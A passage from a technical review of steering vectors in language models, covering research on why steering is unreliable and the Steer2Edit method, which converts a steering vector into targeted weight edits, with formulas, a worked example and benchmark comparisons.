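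Steering can also push some individual answers the wrong way even when it works on average. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes using Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 English multiple-choice data sets. DiffMean vectors were more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success, but they measured separation by the raw difference between the groups, which doesn't account for variation within each group.

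An operator can run Braun's check on translated sentence pairs before steering. If the Slovak-minus-English activation differences point in very different directions, their average is unlikely to work for every prompt. Nobody has yet shown that the check predicts whether language vectors will work.

### Turning a vector into weight edits

Instead of shifting every token, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. Their aim is to do less damage. For each component with output matrix $W_i$, the edit is

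$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad k_i = W_i^\top v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector at that place in the model, and the hats mean that a vector has length 1. The choice of $k_i$ makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already pushes along $v_i$. The size depends on $g_i$, the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\, 0)}{c}$$

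The threshold $\tau$ prevents edits to weakly related components, and $c$ sets the overall size of the edits. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$, a component with $g_i = 0.5$ gets an edit of size 0.375, and one with $g_i = 0.1$ gets none. A component with $g_i = -0.4$ gets an edit of −0.25, which weakens its effect against $v_i$.

Sun and colleagues compared methods at matched accuracy on unrelated tasks. *Steer2Edit* beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, averaged over two models per task, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, a DiffMean vector did about as well as *Steer2Edit* on refusals. The DiffMean baseline always used a layer one third of the way through the model, while Sun and colleagues tuned three settings for their own method, so a better layer might narrow the gap.

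All of these tests were in English. Because the edit's effect depends on $k_i$, it could leave unrelated languages unharmed, but it could also fail in languages whose inputs overlap little with $k_i$, as English fact edits did in Hindi. Running the test plan on *Steer2Edit* would show which effect is larger.
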